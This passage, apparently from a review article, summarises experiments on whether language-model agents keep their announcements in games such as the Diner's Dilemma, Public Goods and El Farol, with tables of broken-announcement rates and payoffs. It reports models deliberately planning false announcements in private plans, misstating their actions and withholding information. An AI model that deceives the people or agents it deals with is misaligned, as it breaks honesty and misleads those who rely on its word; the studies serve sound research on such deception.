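The same three models also deviated in 82 or 83 percent of scenarios in a Public Goods game, where they harmed the group by keeping tokens they were supposed to contribute. The overall figure of 56.6 percent includes both deviations that harmed the group and deviations that didn't. Because the other players never acted, the study can't show whether a model would benefit from honestly announcing its own intended action.

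Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations of 20,428 deviations and rate how clearly they acknowledged breaking a promise. For most models, most explanations scored low because they left out the announcement or mentioned it without admitting to a change. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly pursuing payoffs without reflection, not deliberately deceiving anyone. The evidence for this is limited, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model may say little about a promise it didn't make.

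### When models write their own announcements

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested eight models, each of which chose its action before writing a message to the other player. Farrell accepted that Aumann's objection applies to speakers who have already chosen their action. The models, which included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Opus and Llama 3 70B, are all several generations old, and each played every game 144 times.

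The eight models together misstated their action in 19 percent of trials in Matching Pennies, 15 percent in the Stag Hunt and 6 percent in a game where every payoff was zero. In Matching Pennies, the rate fell to 4 percent when the other player had already chosen and a lie could no longer help. The number of misstatements in Matching Pennies ranged from none by GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71 by Llama 3. Taylor and Bergen measured only what the models said, so their results don't show whether the misstatements benefited the models.

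In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents each wrote a private plan, announced their actions one after another, and then acted. In the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. In the El Farol game, players who go to a bar score 10 if fewer than half the players go and −5 otherwise, and players who stay at home score 0.

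The table covers groups in which all five agents used the same model. Each cell gives the share of announcements broken and the average payoff per round. The last column gives the highest average payoff the group could reach:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7%, 2.00 | 26.7%, 2.00 | 98.4%, 2.99 | 3.00 |
| Public Goods | 25.5%, 5.15 | 19.8%, 5.59 | 87.6%, 5.38 | 7.50 |
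| Weakest Link | 15.3%, 0.62 | 0%, 5.00 | 25.0%, 2.44 | 5.00 |
| El Farol | 49.3%, −0.88 | 36.6%, 0.71 | 98.6%, 0.01 | 4.00 |

The models planned many of their deviations from what they announced. In the Diner's Dilemma, over 96 percent of the deviations by GPT-5.2 and Llama appeared in their private plans. GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 percent of its deviations in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless at least one player gives up a small gain. A written plan may not show what led to the action, though. The prompt also asked separately what the model would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

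Keeping one's word didn't guarantee a good payoff. In the Weakest Link game, Claude's agents kept their word every time and earned the maximum, but GPT-5.2's kept theirs about 85 percent of the time and earned very little. A group that honestly announces low effort still gets a low payoff. In the Public Goods game, both models became much more honest between the first round and the last. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07. By the last round, GPT-5.2's agents were mostly announcing, truthfully, that they would contribute nothing, and their average payoff was 5.03, almost exactly what players get if nobody contributes.

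The El Farol game should suit announcements made in turn, because the first two speakers could say "go" and the other three could stay at home, for an average payoff of 4. No model came close to that average. Llama's agents almost always announced that they would go and then stayed at home, so they earned almost nothing. Shi and colleagues ran the games only with announcements, so it isn't clear whether the announcements helped or hurt.

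When Shi and colleagues mixed models in the Diner's Dilemma, Llama usually lost. A single Llama agent that spoke first averaged 0.82 among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The researchers think Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as nonbinding.

Llama's belief in false announcements explains its losses to GPT-5.2 better than its losses to Claude. GPT-5.2 was deceptive 79 percent of the time in these groups, and Claude only 14 percent. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents almost always ordered the expensive dish, so they must usually have said so honestly. Llama still ordered the cheap dish about half the time, so its losses to Claude came mostly from responding poorly to true announcements.

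False announcements could also benefit a listener who ignored them. In Shi and colleagues' El Farol game, four Llama agents kept saying they would go to the bar, and a single Claude agent that spoke first usually went anyway and found it uncrowded. Their table shows that Claude averaged 7.40 and the Llama agents averaged 0.04, although they describe the payoff gaps in this game as small.

All of these experiments required the agents to announce something, but a real speaker can often say nothing. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.4 agents communicate freely while gathering resources. The agents withheld information and sent no deceptive messages in 61 to 93 percent of the rounds with planned deception, depending on their goals.
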